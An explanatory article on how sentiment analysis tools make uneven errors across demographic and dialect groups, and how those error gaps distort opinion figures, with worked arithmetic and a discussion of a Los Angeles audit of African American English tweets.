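# Sentiment analysis bias across user groups: how differences of demographics and personality distort automated measures of opinion

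## What sentiment tools measure and what it means to misread a group

Sentiment analysis is the automatic labelling of text as positive, negative or neutral. *Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020), a survey of the research, traces the field to programs that sorted customer reviews around 2000. It has since spread to news, novels and tweets. Analysts usually label thousands of texts, add up the labels and report the total as an opinion figure, a measure of what a public feels. A tool is biased across user groups when it makes more errors, or different errors, on text by one group (women, say, or older people, or speakers of a particular dialect) than on text by another. These errors can cause some or all of the difference between the groups' opinion figures.

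Poria, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg*, trace the demand for such measures to individuals, businesses and governments that want people's views on products, political agendas and marketing campaigns. For example, a campaign team wants to know how a speech was received, or a ministry with ten thousand replies to a public consultation wants to know how many are hostile. Political researchers still use the method heavily and criticise it. At RAND, an American policy research organisation, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025), in *Stay Tuned*, compared tools on tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) examines the same problem in the messaging app's channels.

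### From a post to a label

Suppose someone posts, "Another great tax plan. My landlord gets a yacht and I get the bill." Most readers would recognize the mockery and call the post negative. Whether a sentiment tool gives it the same label depends on how the tool works, and there are three main kinds.

A dictionary tool looks up each word in a fixed list. VADER (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014), a free tool for social media text, has a list of about 7,500 words, emoticons and abbreviations. Ten paid online raters scored every candidate, without any context, from −4 to +4, and the list holds the averages, such as 3.1 for "great", 1.9 for "good", 0.9 for "okay", −1.5 for "sucks" and −2.5 for "horrible". Hutto and Gilbert removed entries that averaged zero and entries on which the raters disagreed widely. If half the raters had read a slang word as praise and the other half as an insult, Hutto and Gilbert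 would have removed it, and VADER would skip it even in posts by people to whom its meaning is clear.

VADER adds up the word scores to a total *s* and converts it to a score between −1 and 1 with the formula *s*/√(*s*² + 15). If "great" is the only word in the tax post that is on the list, *s* is 3.1 and the post scores 3.1/√24.61, or 0.62, which wrongly marks it as clearly positive.

A few rules adjust for context, though none covers the yacht example. *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, the version of the program by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, multiplies a word's score by −0.74 when a negation is nearby, so "The tax plan is not great" scores −0.51. The word "but" halves the scores of words before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5. The scores in "The tax plan is good but the rollout is horrible" therefore add up to 0.95 − 3.75 = −2.80, which the formula converts to −0.59.

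Other dictionary tools are cruder. Psychologists have used LIWC for decades, and the version that Hutto and Gilbert examined lists 406 positive words and 499 negative ones without rating their strength. It therefore scores "exceptional" food and "okay" food the same.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of using such a list. Annotators label some thousands of texts, a program converts each text into a row of numbers, and a learning procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the annotators' labels as closely as possible. The developer then tests the model on labelled examples that were not used in training. Since the late 2010s, most developers have started from a model that has already learned general patterns of language from raw text. BERT, the best known of these, learned from about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books, and Mohammad notes that a few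 thousand labelled sentences can then be enough to adapt it to a task.

What such a classifier does with the tax post depends on its examples. If they include plenty of mock praise that annotators marked as negative, it has a fair chance. If the annotators missed the joke, the classifier will learn to miss it too. (Human readers often disagree about tone, which makes the choice of annotators a problem of its own.)

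With a large language model, the analyst writes an instruction, adds the post and gets back a label or a score. Training examples can help but aren't required. Griswold and colleagues tried four kinds of instruction: one asked for the sentiment of a tweet, one for its stance towards Biden or Trump, one for stance with four scored tweets as examples, and one took the model through intermediate steps of reasoning. The wording affected the results, and the plain request for sentiment did relatively badly, especially on tweets that mentioned both candidates. Individual scores also varied between runs, typically by no more than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, even at the setting meant to make the output repeatable. A model of this kind can in principle connect the landlord's yacht with the writer's bill, but an analyst has to test whether it interprets every group's way of joking equally well.

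### From labels to a national figure

Suppose an analyst collects 10,000 posts that contain the words "tax plan", the tool labels 4,500 of them negative, and the result is published under the headline "45% of the country is against the plan". That conclusion follows only if each post comes from a different person, the platform's users represent the country, negative language means opposition to the plan, and the tool's labels are correct. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others are right.

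The search term also matters, because a search for the plan's name misses a post that reads "so the landlords win again". A broader search would include such posts, but they are harder to label. In *Stance Detection*, a guide for political scientists, Burnham (2023) used tweets and congressional newsletters that human coders had labelled for approval of Trump. The coders disagreed on 19.5% of the documents that mentioned Trump by name and 34.0% of those that did not. If one group tends to name the plan and another tends to allude to it, a narrow search undercounts the second group and a broad one leaves it with less reliable labels.

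Measuring how often a tool's labels are correct requires comparing them with reference labels, usually ones that human readers have agreed on. The detection rate is how often the tool finds a feeling in texts that express it, and the false alarm rate is how often it reports that feeling in texts that don't. Here are invented counts for negative feeling in 1,000 posts from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
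|---|---|---|
| Negative according to the reference label | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, the tool labels negative | 320 | 240 |
| Not negative according to the reference label | 600 | 600 |
| Of these, the tool labels negative | 60 | 90 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 15% |

An error gap is the difference in an error rate between two groups. The tool misses 20% of the negative posts in group A and 40% in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. The false alarm rate is 5 points higher for group B. Both groups are equally unhappy, yet the tool labels 38% of A's posts negative and 33% of B's, because B's extra false alarms only partly offset its extra misses. A tester who pooled all 2,000 posts would find 80.5% of the labels correct and see no sign of the difference between the groups.

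### Four explanations of one difference

Suppose the tax plan figures are less negative for people under 30 than for people over 60. This difference could have several causes, which call for different remedies.

If younger people mock the plan with words like "great" more often than older people do, a dictionary tool will count some of their anger as approval. This error depends on who wrote the text, so it is a form of author bias, the main subject here.

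Mention bias depends on whom a text mentions. A tool might give "My elderly neighbour read the tax plan" a lower score than "My young neighbour read the tax plan", though neither sentence expresses any feeling and anyone could have written either. People often confuse the two biases because both concern groups and distort scores. The biases can also overlap in practice. If older users write more often about elderly people, a tool that scores mentions of elderly people lower will make older users seem more negative.

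But the difference may be real. Perhaps the plan taxes pensions, older people are angrier about it, and the tool has labelled them correctly. An analyst who adjusted the tool until both age groups got the same average score would then erase a true finding. Unequal scores alone are therefore poor evidence of bias, and the better test is whether the tool's error, measured against a reference label, differs between the groups.

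Finally, the sample may be unrepresentative. Suppose that 30% of adults under 30 and 50% of all other adults dislike the plan, and that the under-30s make up a fifth of the adult population but write half of the posts. The true national figure is 46%, but the posts would give 40% even if every label were correct. Griswold and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their data, which came from a list of Twitter users that leaned towards people who post often. They took each sampled tweet from a different user, which stops one account from counting many times but does not make the users resemble the electorate. What people choose to post is also skewed. Mohammad cites research that people share good news about their own lives more readily than bad news, but lean towards complaints when they post about products.

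A perfect tool would remove author bias and mention bias, but the sample would still be lopsided. Weighting the sample to match the population corrects that but leaves both biases in place, and it can make the overall estimate less accurate if it gives more weight to the group that the tool misreads most.

### Sentiment is not stance

The step from negative language to opposition needs separate treatment, because it can fail when the sample is good and every sentiment label is right. Compare two invented posts:

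- "What a wonderful day, the tax plan is dead."
- "It makes me furious that senators keep blocking the tax plan."

The first expresses positive feeling from someone who opposes the plan, and the second expresses anger from someone who supports it. Burnham gives an example from real politics: "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" He distinguishes sentiment, which is positive or negative emotional valence, from stance, which is how a person would answer a proposition. People can state a position without expressing any emotion about it. "I'm voting for Joe Biden" might come from an enthusiast or from someone who considers him the least bad option. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020), a survey of the field, includes a tweet with neutral sentiment that clearly opposes legal abortion.

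Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, had annotators label 4,163 tweets for stance on five targets, among them Hillary Clinton, feminism and the legalisation of abortion. In separate rounds, annotators labelled the sentiment of the same tweets without seeing the target. To test how well a flawless sentiment tool could detect stance, the researchers took the human sentiment labels as given and, for each target, translated positive into "for" and negative into "against", or the reverse, whichever worked better.

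They scored the results with a measure that rewards finding true cases without raising false ones, where 100 is perfect. The flawless sentiment tool averaged 53.1, and a simple classifier trained on stance labels averaged 58.0. Neither score was good, but the gap was wide on some targets. On abortion, the sentiment tool scored 41.3, barely more than the 40.3 for giving every tweet the most common label, while the stance classifier scored 66.4. Sentiment did carry some information about stance, notably for Clinton, but improving sentiment tools cannot raise these scores further because the tool tested was already flawless.

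Griswold and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion for a political measure. They gathered 20,442 tweets in which members of Congress mentioned Biden or Trump around the 2020 election. Party is a good guide to stance in these tweets, as the two correlated at 0.87 in a hand-scored sample, where 1 would be a perfect match. VADER's scores for the tweets about Biden correlated with party at only 0.19. GPT-4o, a language model long since overtaken by newer ones, reached 0.80 when the instruction asked for stance towards Biden. Hutto and Gilbert had found VADER better than individual human raters at sorting tweets into positive, negative and neutral, but they were testing it on sentiment, not stance.

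Using sentiment in place of stance can also cause more errors for one group than for another. In the tweets that Mohammad and colleagues collected, 27% of those against a target expressed an opinion about someone or something else, such as a rival candidate, compared with 5% of those in favour. The flawless sentiment tool scored 30 on these indirect tweets and 61 on tweets about the target itself. A group that mostly opposes a policy is therefore likely to have its position misread more often than a group that mostly supports it, even if the tool handles both groups' language equally well.

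## Working out how much an error gap changes an opinion figure

An error gap is usually larger than the false difference it causes. In the invented counts for groups A and B, the detection rates were 20 points apart, but the shares of posts labelled negative were 5 points apart. How much of the gap appears in the opinion figure depends on how common the feeling is, which error rate differs and who wrote the posts.

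### The observed share

The posts that a tool labels negative are a mixture. Some are truly negative, and the tool found them. The others are false alarms. Adding the two parts gives

observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Epidemiologists have long worked with this problem. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of how many people have a disease. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) applies the same formula to a classifier that separates members of the public from officials in recordings of city council meetings. In the test data, the classifier recognised 538 of 692 cases of public speakers (77.7%) and wrongly labelled 63 of 1,069 officials as public (5.9%). The public made up 39.3% of the test data, but the classifier's count gave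 34.1%.

For a sample that mixes groups, the analyst multiplies each group's observed share by its share of the posts and adds up the results.

### False differences and false trends

Suppose that 40% of women's posts and 40% of men's posts about the tax plan are negative. The tool detects 80% of the women's negative posts and 70% of the men's, and it wrongly labels 10% of each group's other posts as negative.

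- Women: 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 38%
- Men: 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 34%

The tool reports a 4-point difference that does not exist, which is the 10-point detection gap multiplied by the true share of 40%. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the gap is realistic. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) found more errors on men's posts across many tools. They express the effect on a comparison as a percentage called the bias attribution factor.

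The same gap can hide a real difference. If 46.7% of the men's posts were negative, the tool would report 38% for both sexes, and the analyst would conclude that they felt the same.

A change in who is posting is enough to create a false trend. If men write 40% of the posts, the total is 0.60 × 38% + 0.40 × 34% = 36.4%. If their share rises to 70% the next month, the total falls to 35.2%. On a chart, the public would appear slightly more favorable to the plan, even though nobody has changed their mind.

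The mix of people who post does change, sometimes during the events whose effect on opinion is being measured. *Online and Social Media Data As an Imperfect Continuous Panel Survey* (Diaz, Gamon and colleagues, 2016) examined English-language tweets and a large panel's web searches about Barack Obama and Mitt Romney before the 2012 US election. Men wrote 64% of the tweets but made up 46% of voters. Around the three presidential debates, men's share of the tweets changed by 8, 5 and 3 points from one day to the next, as more women joined in. On the last day of the Democratic convention, men made only 33% of the searches, compared with an average of 55%.

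With the error rates in the tax example, an 8-point fall in men's share would raise the negative total by about 0.3 points, and a 22-point fall would raise it by 0.9. These small effects matter for a tracker that reports half-point movements, but much less for a claim that opinion swung by ten points.

A change in what people write could distort the figure more. On the day before the first debate, 62% of the election tweets that Diaz and colleagues collected contained a link. On the day of the debate, only 12% did, as people moved from sharing articles to commenting live. A sentiment tool may be less accurate on debate-night jokes than on headlines. If its detection rate fell from 80% to 70% for everyone, the reported share would drop from 38% to 34% with no change in opinion or in the mix of authors.

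### Rare opinions

The formula weights a gap in detection by the share of posts that express the feeling, and a gap in false alarms by the share that don't. The table shows the false difference that a 10-point gap of either kind causes between two groups with the same true share.

| True share in both groups | Detection 80% and 70%, false alarms 10% | False alarms 10% and 20%, detection 80% |
|---|---|---|
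| 5% | 0.5 points | 9.5 points |
| 20% | 2 points | 8 points |
| 40% | 4 points | 6 points |
| 60% | 6 points | 4 points |

At a true share of 5%, the false alarm gap makes the tool report 13.5% for one group and 23% for the other. Most of the cases it counts in either group are false alarms. An analyst looking for a rare opinion, such as open hostility to an obscure minister, should therefore worry about false alarms first, even if the tool's developers advertise its detection rate.

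Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner warn in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys* that even very low measurement error can lead to wrong conclusions about rare groups and behaviours, such as voting by non-citizens. If one citizen in a thousand ticks the wrong citizenship box, a survey of 50,000 citizens will record about 50 of them as non-citizens, and some of those 50 will have voted.

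### Net sentiment

Many trackers publish net sentiment, the positive share of posts minus the negative share. Suppose 20% of a group's posts are positive and 50% are negative, for a true net score of −30. A tool that mislabels a fifth of each kind as neutral, and makes no other errors, reports 16% and 40%, or −24. If it mislabels two fifths, it reports −18. These errors move the score towards zero whether the group's opinion is positive or negative, so the more of a group's posts the tool mislabels this way, the more moderate the group looks.

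Reversed labels distort the net score more than missed ones, because each moves a post from one side to the other. If the tool labels a fifth of the negative posts positive, as a dictionary tool might with sarcasm, and labels everything else correctly, it reports 30% positive and 40% negative, for a net score of −10.

### Equal error rates and real differences

A tool with no error gap can still get a comparison wrong if the groups really differ. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, give an example from their work on how often party manifestos and news articles appeal to values such as security. Suppose a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences, and a classifier detects half of the cases in both, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It reports 11.3% and 7.7%, which shrinks the difference from 8 points to 3.6.

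When two groups have the same error rates, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by a single factor, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, which is 0.45 here. The difference shrinks because misses lower the figure more for the group where the value is common, and false alarms raise it more for the group where it is rare. The groups stay in the same order, but the change in size matters if a report calls one group "twice as negative" as another.

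Error rates in real data are seldom equal across groups. For the value "Universalism: concern", Yeste and Rosso's classifier raised false alarms on 8.1% of the manifesto sentences without it and 2.8% of the news sentences without it. It detected 55% of the true cases in manifestos and 41% in news. Both gaps inflate the manifesto count relative to news. Across the 19 values, such inflation happened to offset the shrinkage, and with suitably chosen thresholds the differences between manifestos and news came out at about the right size. But with the same thresholds, differences between the documents' original languages shrank to 58% of their true size. An analyst who has checked one comparison against human labels therefore cannot assume that the next will be right.

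### Why more posts do not help

Collecting more posts reduces sampling error, the random variation from having drawn these posts and not others, but it doesn't reduce the tool's error. With 1,000 posts from each sex, the false 4-point difference in the tax example has a 95% margin of error of about ±4.2 points, so a cautious analyst would not report it. With 10,000 from each, the margin falls to ±1.3 points, and with 100,000 to ±0.4, which makes the same false difference look beyond doubt.

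Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, named a similar effect the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Meng was concerned with bias in who gets into a sample. In polling on the 2016 US election, this selection bias made a huge sample no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400 people, a 99.98% loss of effective size. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), on the 2024 election, shows that if the bias stays fixed, the error measured in standard errors increases with the square root of the sample size.

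Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object that the framework behind this work does not account for measurement error, so its formulas do not transfer directly to a tool that misreads text. The square-root rule still applies, because the false difference stays at 4 points while the standard error shrinks as the number of posts grows. That difference equals 1.9 standard errors with 1,000 posts from each sex and 18.6 with 100,000.

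Yeste and Rosso saw this kind of false confidence in their own results. When they averaged the classifier's probabilities, one of several methods they used, they found 13 significant differences between manifestos and news, but 5 of these were not significant in the expert labels. The usual confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so it "stays narrow around the wrong number".

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Using 100 human labels avoided false positives better than using 100,000 model labels. The human labels alone gave a false positive rate of about 10%, while combining them with model labels without correction gave 30–40%.

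### What reweighting can fix

If men write too many of the posts, researchers usually give men's posts less weight. In the terms of *TED-On* (2019), a catalogue of errors in research on online behaviour, this addresses representation errors but not measurement errors, such as a sentiment tool's misses and false alarms.

If half the population in the tax example are men, weighting the first month's posts to match changes the total from 36.4% to 36.0%. This is slightly further from the true 40%, because the weighting gives more influence to the sex that the tool misreads more. The second month's total changes from 35.2% to 36.0%, so the two months now agree and the false trend disappears. Diaz and colleagues recommend weighting to a fixed or representative population partly for this consistency over time. But the total is still 4 points too low. The false difference between women and men also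 remains, because weighting does not change the figure for either group.

### Regression on group membership

Analysts often look for group differences with a regression, which estimates how sentiment varies with each of several characteristics. In the simplest case it has only one, coded 1 for men and 0 for women:

negative label = *a* + *b* × man

The estimate of *b* is the men's average minus the women's. In the tax example, it would be 0 with correct labels but is −0.04 with the tool's labels, the same false gap of 4 points. Adding age and region to the equation does not correct this error if the tool misses a larger share of men's negative posts than of women's at every age and in every region.

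Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) state in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* that errors in the outcome of a regression are harmless only if they are random and average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables. An error gap between men and women generally violates this condition. In their simulation, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

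Classification errors can also distort a coefficient that the analyst had no reason to suspect. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) used Perspective, a toxic-language classifier, to examine 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it wrongly labelled comments toxic more often if they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. The researchers then regressed toxicity on identity disclosure, the number of likes and the interaction of the two. More likes were associated with slightly less toxicity when they used Perspective's labels, but the relationship disappeared when they used human labels. They also reviewed 48 studies that used trained text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported measures of the classifier's performance, but only one corrected its results for the errors.

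Baumann and colleagues found that, with the strongest models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, such errors led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. More of these wrong conclusions came from missing a real effect than from finding one that didn't exist. The risk of a wrong conclusion approached 70% for results close to the threshold of statistical significance.

### When is a gap too large?

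An error gap is too large for a claim if the gap could produce the claimed result by itself. For a difference in percentage points between two groups, each gap is the rate for the group with the higher reported figure minus the rate for the other. If the groups' true shares were equal, the reported difference would be a weighted average of the detection gap and the false alarm gap, so it could not exceed the larger of the two. With a detection gap of 10 points and no false alarm gap, errors alone could produce a reported difference of 4 points, but not one of 15. A 15-point difference therefore means that the group that looks more negative really is, provided that in both groups the tool flags negative posts more often than other posts.

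VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, proved a matching result for ratios in medical data. Errors can fully explain a reported ratio only if the ratio of the detection rates or the ratio of the false alarm rates is at least as large. In the tax example, the reported ratio is 38/34, or 1.12, and the detection ratio is 80/70, or 1.14, so the claim fails because errors alone could explain it. If the tool had reported 51% for women and 34% for men, the ratio would be 1.5. Dividing by 1.14 gives 1.31, the smallest true ratio consistent with those error rates.

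Failing the test does not prove a claim false. If the analyst has good grounds to think that no more than a fifth of either group's posts are negative, a 10-point detection gap can create at most 2 points of false difference, and a reported 4 points would survive. (Solving the formula for the true share is a separate job with its own hazards.)

The measured gap is itself an estimate. If detection rates of 80% and 70% are each measured on 200 negative posts, the gap is 10 points with a margin of error of about ±8. A careful analyst would test the claim against a gap of 18 points, the top of that range, and the 15-point difference would fail that test.

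If nobody has measured the error rates, the analyst can ask how large the error would have to be to explain the difference between groups. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) does this in a comparison of users who say they have ADHD or autism. The researchers lowered the higher-scoring group's scores for a symptom by 1%, then 2%, up to 50%, and refitted the model each time until the difference vanished or reversed. In the tax example, lowering the women's figure by 11% is enough, and a tool could easily be that uneven across groups.

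For a trend, the analyst multiplies the largest plausible shift in a group's share of the posts by the reported difference between the groups. A 30-point shift and a 4-point difference give 1.2 points, so a change in who is posting could account for a reported fall of 1 point but not one of 5. One possible explanation for the larger fall is that the tool's error rates changed as people's writing changed, which the analyst can check by having annotators label posts from before and after the fall.

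## Deciding whose reading counts as correct: the evidence from African American English

All the calculations so far took the reference labels as given, but people supply those labels, and they disagree. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, repeat an example from earlier research: white readers may take "You're a fool" as an insult, while in African American communities the phrase often signals banter. If annotators mistake such banter for an insult, a tool is scored as correct for labelling the post negative and wrong for recognising the joke.

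### Who should label the posts

Sentiment labels usually come from outside annotators, such as crowdworkers with no particular link to the people who wrote the posts. They are cheap and easy to find, and having several label the same post evens out individual mistakes. They are also the right judges when a company wants to know how the general public will react to an advert. But a measure of opinion is supposed to report what the writers felt, and outsiders who don't know an idiom will tend to misread it in the same way, so hiring more of them makes the label more stable without correcting the shared error.

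Members of the author's community are more likely to know the idiom, but they can still misread what the author meant. The analyst also has to decide who belongs to the community, and may find only a few people who do.

Writers know best what they meant, and some researchers have collected writers' labels for their own text, but an analyst working with old public posts can rarely ask the people who wrote them.

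Whose reading counts as correct matters most when the writers' language differs from the annotators'. African American English is a rule-governed variety of English used in many African American communities. For example, the "be" in "They be the real troublemakers" marks something habitual. Not all African Americans speak it, and some other people use features of it.

### How far readers disagree

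Even trained readers disagree a good deal. For Rashid (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*, two experts labelled the sentiment of 200 Reddit posts and gave the same label to 59.0% of them. That number flatters them, because two people who label at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

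Rashid reports a kappa of 0.344, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement is what two annotators would reach if each kept their own proportions of positive, negative and neutral labels but assigned them at random. Here it works out to about 37.5%, so the experts' agreement was 21.5 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 62.5. By a common convention, this kappa counts as fair, as do all values from 0.21 to 0.40, while values up to 0.60 count as moderate and up to 0.80 as substantial.

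The two experts later agreed on a consensus label for each post. Google's Gemini-3-Flash disagreed with the consensus on 52 of 150 test posts, including 29 on which the experts had initially disagreed. Some of the model's apparent errors may therefore match the label one expert originally chose.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when a label is very common or very rare. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion in voice conversations, a human coder marked one feature as present in all 19 conversations and a language model marked it in 17. They agreed on 89.5% of the conversations, yet kappa is 0, because a model that picked 17 conversations at random would have agreed with the coder just as often. A low kappa for a rare emotion such as fear is therefore weak evidence that the annotators read the texts badly.

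*A Battle of Opinions* (2025) reports kappa for every pair among six people who labelled 100 tweets about part of Khayelitsha, a township in South Africa. The values run from 0.20 to 0.58, and the five lowest all involve the same person. That rater may have been careless or may have noticed something the other five missed, and kappa can't distinguish between these explanations.

The usual remedy for disagreement among raters is a majority vote. A version of RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) trained on tweets agreed with the majority of the six raters at 0.73, higher than the agreement between any two raters. VADER's agreement with the majority was 0.40. These figures measure how well a tool matches the typical rater. If the odd one out had been the only rater from Khayelitsha, the vote would have overruled the one local reading, and RoBERTa's score would still have been 0.73.

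Weigle (2026), in *Nobody Truly Agrees on Sentiment*, adds three large language models (Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-4-Maverick) to what appears to be the same comparison. The six people again reached only fair agreement. Asking for a simpler judgement, such as negative or not negative, raised agreement among people and tools alike. The language models agreed substantially with one another, but the RoBERTa model still came closest to the people. Agreement between language models is therefore weaker evidence of a correct reading than it seems, since models trained on similar text can share a misreading.

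Other researchers have found much higher agreement. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people rated comments for sentiment, insult, dehumanisation and hate speech. Their agreement on sentiment was 0.779 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Nine language models agreed with the median human rating at an average of 0.896, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, also found high reliability on sentiment, with 33 annotators and 100 texts. Some of the contrast with the Khayelitsha tweets probably comes from the measures and the material, since an openly hateful comment is easier to rate than a dry remark about safety in a township.

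Disagreement between annotators would do less harm if it were random, because the errors would partly cancel out. In *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, Ding, You and colleagues tested whether it depends on who the annotators are. They asked more than 1,000 crowdworkers for their demographic details and had them rate sentiment in material that combined several channels of communication. Ratings differed significantly between demographic groups, both for the full material and for each channel alone. They then scored the same predictions from existing machine learning models against different groups' labels, and accuracy at telling positive from negative varied by more than 4.5 points depending on whose labels they used. If an auditor finds a 4-point error gap between two groups of writers whose texts were labeled by different annotators, the gap may only reflect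 a difference between the annotators.

### The Los Angeles study

Dorn and colleagues centred an audit on the choice of annotators. They began with 5.8 million geotagged tweets from Los Angeles County, posted between September 2010 and November 2014. Dropping very short tweets and tweets with links left 2.7 million.

Twitter does not record anyone's dialect, so the researchers gave each tweet a dialect density score. A program searches for features that linguists have documented, including habitual "be", the absent "is" in "She a nurse", "done" for a completed action ("she done left already"), spellings of "ain't" and slang such as "finna". It scales each feature from 0 to 1 and takes the average. The score correlated at 0.68 with the African American share of the population in the city neighbourhood a tweet came from, and at −0.66 with the white share.

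Dorn and colleagues drew 875 tweets for the audit, about half of them dialect-heavy (a score of 0.07 or more). Twelve annotators rated joy, love, surprise, anger, sadness, fear and disgust as absent, slight or strong. Three were African American speakers of the dialect (the in-group), and the other nine did not speak it. Only the in-group's ratings counted towards the reference label for dialect-heavy tweets, while both groups' ratings counted for the rest. The researchers call the results "silver" rather than "gold" labels because a few people cannot speak for a whole community.

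The in-group annotators agreed with one another about anger more closely (kappa 0.71) than the outsiders did (0.50). Higher agreement doesn't prove that the in-group's labels were accurate, but it is what one would expect if the in-group knew the idiom and the outsiders were partly guessing.

Four of the seven tools the researchers tested performed reasonably well overall. SpanEmo and RoBERTa-GoEmotions are trained classifiers. Three of the 21 recent papers on emotion that the researchers surveyed had used SpanEmo. GPT-4o-mini is a small language model from OpenAI, and Latimer is built on it with extra training on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications. The table gives each tool's error rate on dialect-heavy tweets divided by its error rate on the other tweets.

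| Tool | False anger | False disgust | Missed joy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanEmo | 2.3 | not stated | 1.8 |
| RoBERTa-GoEmotions | 2.3 | 2.5 | not stated |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Latimer | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

Ratios can mislead when the underlying rates differ. SpanEmo has one of the lowest ratios for false anger but by far the largest gap in percentage points. Among tweets that contained no anger, it wrongly detected anger in 60% of the dialect-heavy ones and 25% of the rest. GPT-4o-mini's false anger rate averaged 12%, which with a ratio of 2.8 implies roughly 20% for dialect-heavy tweets and 7% for the rest. Its miss rate for joy averaged 9%, or very roughly 16% and 4%.

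For an opinion figure, the gap in points is what matters. Suppose that a fifth of the tweets in each set are truly angry and that the tool detects anger equally well in both. By the formula for the observed share, SpanEmo would make the dialect-heavy set look 28 points angrier and GPT-4o-mini about 10 points angrier, when there is no difference at all. (The audit covers emotions rather than sentiment, but an analyst who counts anger as negative and joy as positive would inherit these errors.)

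Averages hid the problem. Taken over all the emotions, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate was 69% on dialect-heavy tweets and 70% on the whole sample.

The researchers' very low threshold for detecting emotions probably made SpanEmo look worse. The tool scores each emotion, and they counted an emotion as present at 0.05 or above. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms in both sets and perhaps a different gap between them. The threshold can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o-mini names emotions directly, without such a threshold, and shows a larger ratio.

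The researchers added worked examples to the language models' instructions, using tweets that the other authors had misunderstood and explanations by speakers of the dialect, but overall performance barely changed.

### Dialect or swearing

To see which words and constructions influence the labels, Dorn and colleagues regressed each annotator's and each tool's ratings on the dialect features. For the outside annotators, the n-word had the largest average effect, at 0.29, compared with 0.17 for the in-group. For the tools, compounds such as "random-ass" were the most influential feature, at 0.24, again compared with 0.17 for the in-group. The researchers favour the explanation that people who grew up with these words can tell an affectionate or playful use from a hostile one, while outsiders and tools react to the word itself.

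The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The n-word's average effect on the tools was 0.20, hardly more than its effect on the in-group, and the averages exclude coefficients that were not statistically significant. Together, the dialect features accounted for 27% of the variation in SpanEmo's anger ratings, 17% in GPT-4o-mini's, and 20% in the in-group annotators'. GPT-4o-mini's anger ratings were therefore, if anything, slightly less tied to these features than the annotators' ratings were.

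The dialect density score counts the n-word and "-ass" compounds as dialect features, so tweets with this kind of swearing are more likely to count as dialect-heavy. The false anger gap therefore mixes the effect of grammar and vocabulary with the effect of profanity. Comparing only tweets without profanity would help to separate the two, as would comparing pairs of tweets with the same content in two dialects. Separating them matters a great deal for fixing the tool, but it doesn't matter much for estimating how wrong a figure is, because real posts contain the swearing too.

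### Could the labels have created the gaps?

The in-group annotators marked more emotion than the outsiders in both sets of tweets, except that the outsiders marked more disgust on dialect-heavy tweets. Since only in-group labels counted for the dialect-heavy half, the researchers measured the two halves against different standards. Whether this inflates a gap depends on the type of error.

Generous labeling could inflate the figures for missed joy. Suppose strict annotators find joy in 80 tweets and a tool catches 76 of them, a miss rate of 5%. More generous annotators find joy in the same 80 tweets plus 20 fainter cases, of which the tool catches half. The tool now misses 14 of 100, nearly triple the earlier rate, although its output hasn't changed. The in-group annotators also agreed less on joy than on anger, with a kappa of 0.50. GPT-4o-mini's fourfold ratio may well reflect a real weakness,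 but the size of the ratio is unreliable.

Generous labelling should instead normally lower the rate of false anger, because a tool that flags a tweet is correct once the annotators have marked it as angry. The rate would rise if the tool flagged none of the extra angry tweets, because the number of false alarms would stay the same while the number of tweets without anger fell. For the rate to rise from 25% to 60% in this way, the in-group would have had to mark 58% of the otherwise calm tweets as angry, and SpanEmo would have had to miss every one of them. But SpanEmo detected 91% of the angry tweets in the sample as a whole.

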